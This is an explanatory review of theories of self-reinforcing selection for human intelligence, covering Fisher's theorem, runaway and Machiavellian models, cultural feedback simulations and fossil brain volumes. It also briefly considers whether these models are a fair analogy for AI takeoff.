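# Self-reinforcing selection for intelligence, and whether the comparison with biological evolution holds for AI

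## What selection is, and what it means for it to reinforce itself

Self-reinforcing selection for intelligence is a hypothesis about human origins. According to this hypothesis, once greater intelligence began to help some ancestral ape survive and reproduce, each gain in intelligence increased the advantage of the next, so the lineage changed faster and faster and surpassed its relatives. Biologists since Darwin have proposed several versions of this feedback. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) treat the human case as a precedent for machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues at length from the record of human evolution that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly surpass human ability.

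Three claims tend to travel together here:

1. Selection for intelligence accelerated among human ancestors.
2. The leading lineage displaced its rivals.
3. AI will do both.

These claims need different evidence, and any one could be false while the others are true. Selection could have sped up in a lineage whose rivals died out for an unrelated reason, or a lineage could have displaced its rivals while changing at a steady pace. Both acceleration and displacement could also have occurred in apes without occurring in software, which people design, copy and pay for.

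Forecasters call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff", and they disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. Many expect recursive self-improvement to drive it, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. Some of this is already happening. Harris (2026) writes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that AI systems play a substantial and increasing role in designing their successors.

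### Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction

Selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. For example, a field might hold 100 annual plants whose seedlings are exactly like their parents. Half the plants leave two surviving seedlings each, and the other half leave four. The next year, the field holds 100 plants of the less fertile type and 200 of the more fertile type, whose share has grown from a half to two thirds. No plant changed during its life, and nobody chose which ones would reproduce more. A variant's fitness is the expected number of offspring per individual, which biologists usually compare with the population average. Here the two fitnesses are 2 and 4, and the average is 3.

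Most traits are messier than this, because offspring resemble their parents only in part. Animal and plant breeders handle the partial resemblance with a formula known as the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the individuals that breed minus the average of the whole population. R, the response, is the average of the next generation minus the average of the present one. h² is the heritability, the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences which parents pass on dependably. Suppose a crop averages 200 cm in height and a breeder takes seed only from plants that average 220 cm, so S is 20 cm. If the heritability is 0.5, the next crop averages 210 cm, because half of the chosen plants' advantage came from good soil, luck and gene combinations that break up in reproduction. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative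 genetic variation*, gives typical heritabilities of 50 per cent or more for adult size and finds the lowest in traits closely tied to fitness, such as fertility. The equation works equally well in the wild, where survival and mating determine which individuals breed.

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher asked what happens when the trait is fitness itself. Harris derives the answer, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in this form:

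M′ − M = V / M

M is the mean fitness of the population now, M′ is the mean fitness one generation later, and V is the variance in fitness, meaning the average squared distance of individuals from the mean. The gain in mean fitness equals the variance divided by the mean. In the field of plants, each plant's fitness differs from the mean of 3 by exactly 1, so V is 1 and the gain should be a third. This matches the result, since next year's 300 plants leave 1,000 seedlings, or 3.33 each.

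The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Harris's derivation leaves out mutation. *Estimating the additive genetic variance for relative fitness* (Arun, Angus-Henry and colleagues, 2025) adds that the environment must stay constant, including the density of the population, and that in sexual species only the dependably inherited part of the variance counts. It cites an analysis of 19 long-term studies of wild vertebrates in which that part averaged 0.185 when fitness is measured relative to the mean. Taken at face value, this is a gain of 18.5 per cent a generation, enough to multiply fitness more than fivefold in ten generations. Nothing in nature grows like that for long, so something must be offsetting the gain. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) points out that the theorem covers only the change caused by selection, and Fisher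 had separate terms for crowding and for a deteriorating environment.

A field experiment shows how large those other terms can be. In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) planted pedigreed seed from three wild populations of partridge pea, an annual legume, near the places it came from. They measured fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed planted. At one Minnesota site in 2015, selection raised mean fitness from 2.02 to 2.19. Seed from the same crosses averaged 0.92 in the next year's conditions and 4.41 the year after. Across the sites, selection raised fitness, though generally by much less than Fisher's theorem predicts, and differences between years were mostly much larger than the gain. The theorem is better used to measure the strength of selection than to forecast where a population will end up.

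### Why selection slows down

In the imaginary field, mean fitness rises by 0.33 in the first year, 0.27 in the second and 0.18 in the third, and it approaches 4 without ever passing it. Selection depends on differences in fitness, and it removes them by favouring one type. Likewise, in Harris's version of the theorem, mean fitness without mutation climbs until the population consists of the fittest type that was there at the start. In *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014) state the general expectation that strong selection in one direction should erode the variance in fitness and so limit later evolution.

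If the fertile plants start out rare, at one in a hundred, the yearly gain grows from about 0.02 in the first year to about 0.34 in the seventh before declining. Throughout, a fertile plant leaves twice as many seedlings as its neighbour, and only the share of fertile plants changes. A temporary rise in the yearly gain is therefore weak evidence that selection is reinforcing itself.

Mutation supplies new differences slowly. According to Hill, the genetic variance that mutation adds to a trait in one generation is typically about 0.1 per cent of the variance that the environment causes. Hill acknowledges that real populations keep a good deal of variation in traits closely tied to fitness, more than theory easily explains. Even so, a steady supply of mutations need not make evolution speed up, or even keep a constant pace.

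The longest-watched case is a set of twelve bacterial populations that has grown in the same sugar solution, under constant conditions, for tens of thousands of generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, measured nine of the populations and found fitness still rising after 60,000 generations, though much more slowly. The curve that best fits the first 50,000 generations puts fitness, relative to the ancestor, at (1 + 0.00515t) to the power 0.095, where t is the number of generations. On that curve, fitness rises 46 per cent in the first 10,000 generations. The measured gain over the 20,000 generations from 40,000 to 60,000 was 5.1 per cent. The slowdown is partly due to diminishing returns, meaning that the same helpful mutation tends to add less to a bacterium that is already fit. *Epistasis and evolution*, a review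 of such experiments, reports similar slowing in yeast and in viruses that infect bacteria.

### How selection can feed on itself

If slowing down is the default, acceleration can last only if growth in a trait strengthens selection for that trait. *Positive feedback and alternative stable states in inbreeding, cooperation, sex roles* (Lehtonen and Kokko, 2012) defines self-reinforcing processes as those in which an increase in a trait selects for further increases, sometimes through a second trait that evolves alongside it. The opposite, in which an increase in a trait weakens selection for it, is at least as common. For example, when animals that specialise in large seeds multiply, large seeds become scarce and animals that eat small ones gain the advantage.

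Self-reinforcing selection is usually called runaway selection, and the textbook example is Fisher's. Females that prefer a showy ornament tend to have sons with the ornament and daughters with the preference, so the two traits spread together, and each increases the other's reproductive advantage.

Fighting can have the same effect. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) models males that display a signal of their size, such as horns, and back down from rivals with bigger signals. A larger signal helps a male because it makes his opponents less aggressive. Because the signal reliably reflects body size, selection for larger signals also produces larger bodies. Larger bodies make every opponent more dangerous, so scaring opponents off becomes even more valuable. In the model, the response to selection on the signal therefore grows with the average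 body size in the population. Selection against larger signals grows too, because bigger horns are a greater burden to carry, and the process runs away only when the feedback is stronger than this opposing selection. Aggression doesn't run away in the model. Its benefit is fixed while its harm to the male increases as everyone becomes more aggressive, so it soon settles at a constant level.

The acceleration in this example comes from the males' environment, which consists of other males and evolves as they do. In the breeder's equation, S rises with the population average instead of staying fixed. Theories of human intelligence propose a similarly changing environment, such as rivals who become cleverer or a growing stock of things worth learning. Even with this feedback, if heritable variation runs out, h² falls towards zero and the response stops, however large S becomes. Lehtonen and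 Kokko note that in models of Fisher's process, even a tiny loss of fitness from being choosy stops the runaway, unless mutation keeps disturbing the trait. Some runaways also need an initial push, because when no male has the ornament and no female wants it, selection keeps both the ornament and the preference from spreading.

### How long one mutation takes

The equations so far deal in averages. Underneath, single mutations arise in single individuals and either disappear or spread until every member of the population carries them, an outcome that geneticists call fixation. Yudkowsky uses two standard rules for a helpful mutation. Let s be its advantage, so that a carrier has fitness 1 + s where the population average is 1, and let N be the size of the population. Then:

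chance of fixation ≈ 2s

time to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a mutation worth one per cent, s = 0.01, in a population of 10,000. Its chance of spreading to everyone is 2 per cent. The other 98 times in 100 it vanishes, usually within a few generations, because its few carriers happen to leave no offspring who inherit it. If it does succeed, the time is 2 × 9.21 / 0.01, or about 1,840 generations. At 25 years a generation that makes some 46,000 years.

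Both rules are approximations. The rule for the chance, known as Haldane's formula, assumes a small advantage and a large population of constant size, according to *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*. Its result must be divided by the variance in offspring number when that variance differs much from 1. In simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, with 200,000 trials for each value of s, the chance is close to 2s when s is small and falls below it as s grows. The rule for the time applies to organisms with a single set of chromosomes, according to Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*. His formula for species with paired chromosomes, (4/s) × ln(2Ns), gives about 2,100 generations for the same s and N, which is the same order of magnitude.

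Making the population a hundred times larger lengthens the time to fixation by only half. The mutation's advantage matters much more, and a feedback would affect single genes by increasing it. If the growth of intelligence doubled the next mutation's advantage to s = 0.02, its chance of fixation would double to 4 per cent and the time would halve to about 920 generations.

Many mutations can spread at once, so the 46,000 years that one takes to spread does not limit the speed of evolution as a whole. It does matter when one mutation is useful only in combination with another, because, as Yudkowsky stresses, the second then gains little from selection until the first has become common. He puts the separation between humans and chimpanzees at a few hundred thousand generations. In 300,000 generations, about 160 mutations with a one-per-cent advantage could spread one after another, or somewhat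 more if each starts to spread before the previous one has finished. He offers this kind of sequential spread as a reason why human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, however intense the selection on them may have been.

### Three things called acceleration

Writers on this subject say that intelligence "accelerated" and can mean any of three things.

The claim that selection for intelligence reinforced itself may mean that this selection became stronger, so that the number of offspring an individual left depended more on its intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this very likely happened, because intelligence is more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions, and armour is less likely to. The claim may instead mean that intelligence itself changed faster, with more brain tissue or problem-solving ability added per thousand generations.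 Or it may mean that what intelligence achieves, in tools, food, population or knowledge, grew faster.

Each can happen without the others. If the selection differential doubles while heritability halves, the trait changes no faster than before. Under selection of constant strength, a trait changes faster as a rare variant that affects it becomes common. Achievements can grow rapidly while brains stay the same. Yudkowsky observes that people accumulated the returns on farming, science and computers without any way to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

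The difference matters most when someone draws lessons for AI from the fossil record. Fossil skulls show changes in a trait, brain size, whereas takeoff concerns what machines can do. Yudkowsky thinks brain size grew either at a steady rate or at a moderately increasing one. He allows that any acceleration may have come entirely from stronger selection, with each unit of selection adding the same amount of intelligence as before. In that case, the brains of human ancestors would not have become any easier to improve.

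## Feedback theories of human intelligence, from Darwin to computer models

If selection for intelligence grew stronger among human ancestors, something in their lives must have kept increasing the advantage of being intelligent. Since 1871, biologists have proposed several feedback loops that could have done this. Only some of these would have made people better at dealing with the world, rather than just with each other.

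### Tools and mates

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that human evolution began with an unusually clever ape that took up tools. Tools helped it survive, so selection favoured apes clever enough to make better ones, and better tools made cleverness more useful. In his account, upright walking, precise hands, smaller teeth and closer cooperation followed. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, a review of theories in this tradition, finds that the fossils contradict Darwin's order of events. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) walked upright for more than two million years before their brains changed much, and used tools for at least a million years before their brains grew. Many other animals also use tools without becoming much cleverer.

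The million-year delay between stone tools and the later change in cognition shows that tools alone were not enough to cause it, but they may still have contributed. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) describes an argument by Vinicius and colleagues that the same delay supports a role for learned skills. They argue that because hominins with ape-sized brains were making stone tools 3.3 million years ago, dependence on tools came first and could have caused the later change in cognition.

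Fisher's runaway, in which an ornament and the preference for it spread together, doesn't require intelligence to have any practical use. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied it to humans in *The Mating Mind* (2000), with wit and inventiveness as the ornaments. However, as Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out, the direction of Fisher's process depends on where the population happens to start. It explains why a preferred trait escalates, but not why that trait was intelligence rather than, for example, long beards.

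### Rivals who keep improving

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compared life in a primate group to a game of chess. An ape that outmanoeuvres its companions gets more food or more mates and leaves more offspring. The next generation is therefore cleverer and harder to outmanoeuvre. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in the 1980s under the name "Machiavellian intelligence", in which the important skills are deception, manipulation and alliance-building.

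An arms race like this has no fixed target, because rivals of the same species inherit the same improvements. A nut, by contrast, is as hard to crack as it was for an ape's grandparents, and once the ape opens nuts reliably, extra cleverness adds little. Ben‐Dor and Barkai argue that if a larger brain brings a constant benefit while its disadvantages keep growing with size, selection settles at an optimum and brains stop growing.

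An arms race also changes what intelligence is worth. An absolute advantage pays whatever anyone else can do: an ape that learns to open nuts eats better even if all its neighbours learn too. A relative advantage pays only while its owner is ahead. Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, model contests between males in which only the relative kind counts:

chance that male i beats male j = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (mᵢ − mⱼ)))

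Here m is the combined strength of the social strategies that a male has learned. A male with m = 3 beats a rival with m = 2 in 62 per cent of their contests. If every male then learns enough to add 10 to his m, the contest is 13 against 12, and the first male's chance of winning is still 62 per cent. All the males have become far more cunning, but none wins more often or is better at finding food, and each has to feed a larger brain. Selection can favour each step of such a race even though the race leaves the population as a whole worse off.

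McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let this kind of race emerge without programming it in. They simulated populations of 50 individuals, each with a small artificial neural network that decided whether to cooperate with a partner over repeated rounds of one of two games. Mutations could add or remove neurons, and every neuron reduced fitness a little. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, although both would gain from cooperating. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner won't. They ran the simulation ten times for each game, with 50,000 generations per run.

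In the snowdrift game, selection for more neurons grew stronger as strategies that respond to a partner's behaviour became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, these strategies strengthened this selection only once at least half of all acts were cooperative. No single strategy drove the selection for more neurons. The best response to the population could change from one generation to the next, and more complex strategies spread because they could beat the existing ones.

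Two further results count against an endless spiral of useful intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more neurons cooperated less on average. With the payoffs used, average earnings rise with the number of cooperative acts, so these populations also earned less. The spiral also kept breaking down because, when cooperation became common, simple networks that always cooperate could spread, and cheats then spread at their expense.

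*Runaway Social Selection* proposes that psychological arms races don't have the limits of physical ones, because the organisation of a brain resembles software and can become more complex indefinitely. This is possible in principle, but the review offers no model of it, and brain size tends to stop increasing in simulations that penalise extra brain tissue.

Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, raise a more basic objection. Tactical deception is more frequent in primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain. But if group life consists of members exploiting one another, it is unclear why any of them stay. Hoofed animals could also exploit each other in their herds, yet they have not evolved similar scheming or similarly large brains. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that Machiavellian behaviour is more likely a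 consequence of living in large groups than the cause of large brains. They add that every major hypothesis about primate brains has supporting evidence, but that nearly all of it is correlational.

### Groups against groups

Darwin had also thought that competition between tribes might be enough to explain human abilities. The biologist Richard Alexander built this into a full theory, which Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed further in 2005. The theory starts with what they call ecological dominance. As hominins became better at coping with predators and competing species, those dangers mattered less, and other hominins became, in Alexander's phrase, "their own principal hostile force of nature". Success then depended on allies. Groups whose members cooperated better won, so each generation faced better-organised opponents and needed greater social skill. *Runaway Social Selection*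 adds a second loop, in the choice of friends. People prefer generous and reliable partners, so they benefit from showing generosity and from judging it well.

In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) asks which kind of joint action could have set such a process going. In his model, each of n group members makes an effort x, and together they achieve n^α × x. The exponent α is their collaborative ability. At α = 1 their efforts simply add up, and above 1 they achieve more together than the sum. Against nature, as in hunting or defence from predators, the group needs a certain absolute level of effort. Members share the proceeds equally, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Nobody contributes unless R exceeds 1, where

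R = (b / cX₀) × n^(α−1)

b is the benefit to each member, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and X₀ is the joint effort that gives an even chance of success. Take eight people, with b and c both 1 and X₀ equal to 4. R passes 1 only when α passes about 1.67, at which point the eight are four times as effective together as the sum of their efforts. A group that doesn't yet collaborate well never gets started.

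When groups fight over a shared supply, a group's success depends only on its effort relative to the other groups, and every group makes some effort. Collaborative ability can then evolve from a low level as long as its fitness penalty is below a threshold, which is about 0.3 for groups of eight. In simulations it rose at a penalty of 0.2 and failed to rise at 0.4. Gavrilets concludes that collaboration probably evolved first in conflicts between groups and that hunters used it later, the reverse of the order Alexander proposed. On this account, the ability evolved because it gave groups an advantage over one another, and it later brought an absolute advantage as well. However, his models leave out language and culture, and they track collaborative ability rather than brain size.

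### Knowledge worth inheriting

Other theories place the feedback in social learning. In gene-culture coevolution, learned knowledge changes which genes selection favours, and those genes change how much people can learn. Kevin Laland and Joseph Henrich are two of its best-known advocates. Markov and Markov (2020) argue in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* that better learners turn more inventions into lasting traditions, a richer stock of traditions makes learning more rewarding, and selection then favours still better learners. Other feedback loops may speed this up. Better food from better techniques can support bigger brains, and longer lives leave more time to pass skills on.

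The whole chain depends on how faithfully people copy. Suppose one person in each generation learns a skill from the last person who had it, and learns it successfully with probability p. Counting the inventor's generation, the skill lasts on average

1 / (1 − p) generations

A tradition copied with 90 per cent fidelity lasts 10 generations on average, and one copied with 95 per cent fidelity lasts 20, because halving the failure rate doubles the tradition's life. The same five-point gain matters far less to poor copyists, since going from 50 to 55 per cent extends the tradition only from 2 generations to 2.2. If a group invents one such skill per generation, it will hold about 10 at a time at 90 per cent fidelity and about 20 at 95. A small genetic improvement in copying can therefore double the number of skills available to learn.

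*A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* cites Lewis and Laland, among others, for the importance of accurate copying. Without it, each person would have to reinvent large parts of every skill, and the time this takes would limit how elaborate a skill could become. The calculation leaves out that one expert can have several pupils, which partly makes up for inaccurate copying in real traditions. A skill then survives as long as each person who has it passes it on successfully to more than one other, on average.

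Researchers have observed knowledge accumulating in the laboratory by having chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes, with each volunteer learning from the previous one. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, designs are more likely to improve from one "generation" to the next with teaching or language, and in larger or partly connected groups. Designs can also improve when nobody understands why the better ones work, provided people copy the successful ones.

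This last result complicates the story about brains, because if picking out successful designs is enough, a culture can improve for a long time without anyone becoming more intelligent. Cultural evolution can also make copying more accurate. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* gives teaching and the simplification of steps as examples, and notes that compulsory schooling arose in response to the Industrial Revolution. So part of the loop can run through habits and institutions, without genetic change.

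In Markov and Markov's model, knowledge about food or tools brings an absolute advantage when food is plentiful but only a relative one when it is scarce. Suppose two groups' hunting efforts are worth 2,000 and 4,000 units of food. If the land supplies 20,000, each group gets the full return on its effort, and doubling its skill doubles its food. If the land supplies only 3,000, the groups divide it in proportion to effort and get 1,000 and 2,000. When both then double their skill, they still get 1,000 and 2,000. Populations soon grow to the limit of their food supply, so even practical knowledge ends up as a way to compete with other groups for food.

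In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the Machiavellian and cultural theories directly by testing 280 children in Vancouver, mostly aged three to six. Each child divided four stickers between two baskets, an adult chose a basket, and the child kept the other. The child had first watched the same adult play against someone else, and could then either copy that player or exploit the adult's habits. Over four rounds the children kept copying, which sometimes lost them stickers. Children who were better at reading other minds copied fewer of the pointless gestures in the demonstration, but they were no better at winning stickers.

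The researchers, who include Henrich, count this in favour of the cultural theory. It is decent evidence about what young children use their social intelligence for, but weaker evidence about ancestral selection. That selection depended on which uses of intelligence led to more offspring, and adults' uses may have mattered more.

Dunbar and Shultz doubt the cultural theory for a different reason. Stone tools stayed the same for very long periods, and changes in them do not match the growth of hominin skulls well, so they provide little evidence that a growing culture drove the growth of brains.

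### What happens in the simulations

The cultural loop is hard to start because a person who copies well bears the disadvantages of a bigger brain immediately, while the richer stock of traditions builds up over generations and is available to everyone. Formal models support this.

Gavrilets and Vose simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals. Genes set two traits: learning ability, which is how easily a male learns a strategy, and cerebral capacity, which is how many strategies he can hold. Both traits start at zero, and higher values of either reduce the chance of surviving to adulthood. Males occasionally invent strategies, other males may learn them, and males who win more contests father more offspring. The runs passed through three phases.

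Almost nothing changes in the dormant phase, which typically lasts 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Learning ability and the capacity to store what one learns are useless without each other, so a mutation that increases only one of them is harmful. The phase ends when mutations for both happen to persist together long enough for their carriers to learn something from others. Learning ability, capacity and the number of strategies in circulation then rise together in what Gavrilets and Vose call a cognitive explosion. They reach high levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or about 125,000 to 250,000 years at 25 years a generation. Growth stops in the saturation phase.

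Reduced survival explains only part of that stop. Learning ability levels off where its harm to survival balances its benefit in mating, but cerebral capacity typically climbs to the highest value the program allows, so the model doesn't show where capacity would have stopped growing by itself. Strategies became simpler on average over time because simple ones spread faster. Gavrilets and Vose warn against applying the model directly to human history, and they don't claim that it explains why the explosion happened in only one lineage.

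Markov and Markov, like Baimel and colleagues, regard this as a model of the cultural loop, despite its title. Their reading is reasonable, because learned strategies accumulate. But the reward is still purely relative, because a strategy helps a male only against rivals who don't know it. The same process can therefore combine cultural feedback with a Machiavellian payoff.

Markov and Markov broadened the set-up in their own simulation, TribeSim. Groups compete for a fixed supply of food, and members of each group compete for shares of what it obtains. Members can learn hunting skills, which benefit the whole group, or tricks for getting a bigger share, which benefit only themselves. Both take up memory, and more memory requires a larger brain that uses more resources. Runaway growth was more likely when the culture contained both kinds of skill than when it contained only one, and this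 mixture allowed it at various levels of competition and migration between groups. Growth was boosted further when learning required a lot of brain tissue but handled complex skills easily, as language presumably does. Competition between groups also eliminated harmful traditions, which selection among individuals could not do.

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) simulated how brain size, group life and the length of childhood evolve together under the demands of acquiring and storing knowledge. When the simulated populations already relied on learning from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of that learning exceeded about 85 per cent. When individuals started out learning mostly alone, which the researchers find more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers acknowledge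 that they biased the model against social learning, so these thresholds may be too high. The results nevertheless agree with the long dormant phase in Gavrilets and Vose's model. In both models the feedback loop is hard to start but powerful once it is under way, which would help explain why many primates learn from one another but only one lineage built up a large culture.

### A human-sized brain from ordinary selection

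These simulations show that feedback can produce growth, but none of them predicts brain size in kilograms. A feedback loop that produces growth in a simulation might still yield a brain half the size of a human one, or one that needs too much energy to sustain. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses a model that predicts actual sizes.

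In the model, a female uses her skills to get energy from four kinds of challenge. She may face nature alone or with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. Her genes determine how much energy goes at each age into growing her brain, her ovarian follicles (which set her fertility) and the rest of her body. The brain uses some of its energy to acquire and remember skills. The model's energy requirements come from measurements, and a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue.

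A 2018 analysis of the model looked for conditions under which the brain and body sizes of known hominins would evolve. A human-sized brain, about 1.3 kg in an adult woman, evolved when the environment was challenging, so that getting food took skill, and each additional skill was also worth only slightly less than the one before. Competition between individuals set off arms races, but these could not sustain human-sized brains and bodies because the energy demands were too high. Cooperation worked against large brains, since an individual could rely on her partner's skill and save the energy a larger brain would use.

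The role of culture here is an interpretation, since the model contains no traditions or teachers. González-Forero reasons that learning could remain beneficial if skilled people can keep drawing on the population's accumulated knowledge, so he refers to "seemingly cumulative culture".

The 2024 version follows evolution step by step and finds something stranger. Brains grow from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg with no direct selection for brain size, or for skill. The only trait directly under selection is the number of follicles. Brains grow because genes that produce a larger brain also tend to produce more follicles later in life. Roughly, summing over ages:

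change in brain size ∝ genetic covariance of brain size with fertility × selection on fertility

The covariance measures how much the two traits vary together because of shared genetic effects. A plant breeder who selects only for height may also get thicker roots for this reason. When González-Forero sets the covariance to zero, the brain doesn't evolve.

This result is easy to overstate. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles, which rules out direct selection for anything else. But the brain still affects fertility indirectly, because it supports the skills that bring in the energy follicles need. At the start of the simulation, larger brains are favourable throughout life once these indirect effects are counted. A breeder using the equation R = h² × S would presumably find that S for brain size was above zero. The result does mean that brains can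 more than double in size even if intelligence brings no benefit beyond helping to feed a mother.

It also weakens a common argument for positive feedback. Markov and Markov hold that the brain, which uses a lot of energy, could hardly have kept growing for two million years without such feedback. In González-Forero's simulation, the share of each kind of challenge and the returns to learning stay fixed while the brain evolves, and the growth eventually stops. Large brains can therefore evolve through ordinary selection after circumstances change. Part of the growth isn't genetic. When he switches the model from the conditions of an early hominin to those of modern humans, the same genes immediately produce larger bodies and brains, close to those of *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus.

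In the simulation, however, the programmer makes that switch. If learning became more beneficial because knowledge was accumulating, the cultural loop may have operated in the part of history that is an assumption in the model. González-Forero says that he has shown why large brains could have evolved, but has not established why they did. The outcome also depends on the ancestral genes at the start of the simulation. Under human conditions, one set of genes leads to a human-sized brain, while with another the brain disappears.

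### Telling the surviving loops apart

These results best support the cultural loop, especially in combination with an environment that demanded skill. Darwin's tool loop remains plausible in a reduced form, with tool use as one kind of learned skill among many. Arms races of wits between individuals or small alliances seem doubtful as the main cause of human brain size, though they may well have shaped what people use their brains for. The results barely test loops that work through mating, because González-Forero's model has only females, who reproduce without mates. By contrast, males compete for mates in Gavrilets and Vose's model, and Miller's theory requires partners who choose.

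Ben-Dor and Barkai propose another feedback loop, which involves the supply of prey. Hunters preferred the largest animals, which breed slowly, so these became scarce. Their descendants had to catch smaller and faster prey, which required better weapons, more planning and more cooperation. More effective hunting then depleted the larger remaining species as well. Ben-Dor and Barkai judge that this hypothesis meets their five criteria for explaining long-lasting change better than its rivals do, though their verdict deserves some discount because they chose the criteria. One criterion is useful even if the prey hypothesis is wrong. It requires that researchers be able to measure the supposed cause without inferring it from its effect. Social theories often fail this test. For example, researchers who estimate the size of ancient groups from brain size can't then use group size to explain brain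 size.

Fossil beds that hunters did not create can show which animals were available, which helps test the prey hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, average prey size should fall before tools and travel distances change, and should hold steady when tools do, as tools did for much of the period between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago. Other carnivores in the same places should show no comparable trend. Some sites can't settle the matter because too much changed in the same period. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago, the climate became more variable, about 85 per cent of the mammal community turned over and a new kind of toolkit replaced the old one.

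Testing the cultural loop would mean measuring the size of ancient populations and the contact between them, which genetic and archaeological evidence can reveal in principle. Larger and better-connected populations should have preceded faster growth in knowledge and in brains. Stone tools are a problem for the theory because the number of steps needed to make one stayed almost flat until roughly 600,000 years ago, long after brains had begun to grow. Skills in finding food or working wood could have accumulated without leaving a trace in stone tools, but supporting the theory would require evidence of them that doesn't come from skulls. Testing the mating loops would mean measuring how unequally ancient men fathered children, because in Gavrilets and Vose's model the explosion comes sooner when winners father more.

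Researchers could also test competing computer models against the same fossil data. González-Forero estimates that a full statistical comparison would take hundreds of thousands of runs. At three days a run, the 2018 method would have needed about 800 years. The new method takes about four minutes a run, so the comparison would take months. He also notes that direct selection for cognitive ability could be added to the model.

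## How fast brains changed under natural selection and under breeding

Whichever of these loops operated, fossil skulls put limits on estimates of how fast it worked. The inside of a skull shows how large the brain was, but very little about how well it performed. For comparison, breeding experiments show how fast brains and other traits can change when people deliberately select for them.

### Brain volumes from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*

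*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) compiles average brain volumes for humans and their extinct relatives. It also uses data on other primates to predict the brain volume typical of a primate with each species' body weight. The volumes and percentages below come from that paper, and the dates are approximate.

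| Species | Lived (years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) | Excess over prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million | 458 | 59% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.3–2.1 million | 464 | 57% |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.4 million | 609 | 98% |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | about 1.9 million | 726 | 77% |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million–110,000 | 969 | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,426 | 201% |
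| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | from 300,000 | 1,478 | 238% |

Part of this growth came with larger bodies. A female *A. africanus* weighed about 30 kg and a female *H. sapiens* about 57 kg. The brain size predicted from those weights rises from 295 to 438 cm³, a factor of 1.5, while actual brain size grew by a factor of 3.2. Brains therefore slightly more than doubled relative to the size predicted from body weight.

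Brain size did not increase in every hominin branch. *Paranthropus boisei*, a heavy-jawed relative that lived alongside early *Homo*, had an average brain size of only 481 cm³. Two members of our own genus had small brains much later. *Homo floresiensis*, about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago with a brain of around 430 cm³, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The species nevertheless made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa while Neanderthals were living in Europe, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³.

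Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, left all three species out of his calculations because they lie off the line leading to modern humans. That makes sense for tracing our ancestry, but a curve drawn only through the ancestors of a large-brained species is bound to rise. It can't show how often lineages of tool-making apes would have ended up with large brains, and *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* are evidence that some did not.

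### Steady, stepped or accelerating

Brain growth at a constant percentage rate appears to speed up when measured in cubic centimetres. If brain volume grew at such a rate from 450 to 1,350 cm³ over two million years, it would increase by about 330 cm³ in the first million years and 570 cm³ in the second. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of brain volume, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line.

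Gingerich merged 14 earlier studies into a single series of 233 skulls and grouped them into intervals of 100,000 years, roughly the precision of their dates. He found four phases:

- little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago;
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago;
- little change from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago;
- growth from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago.

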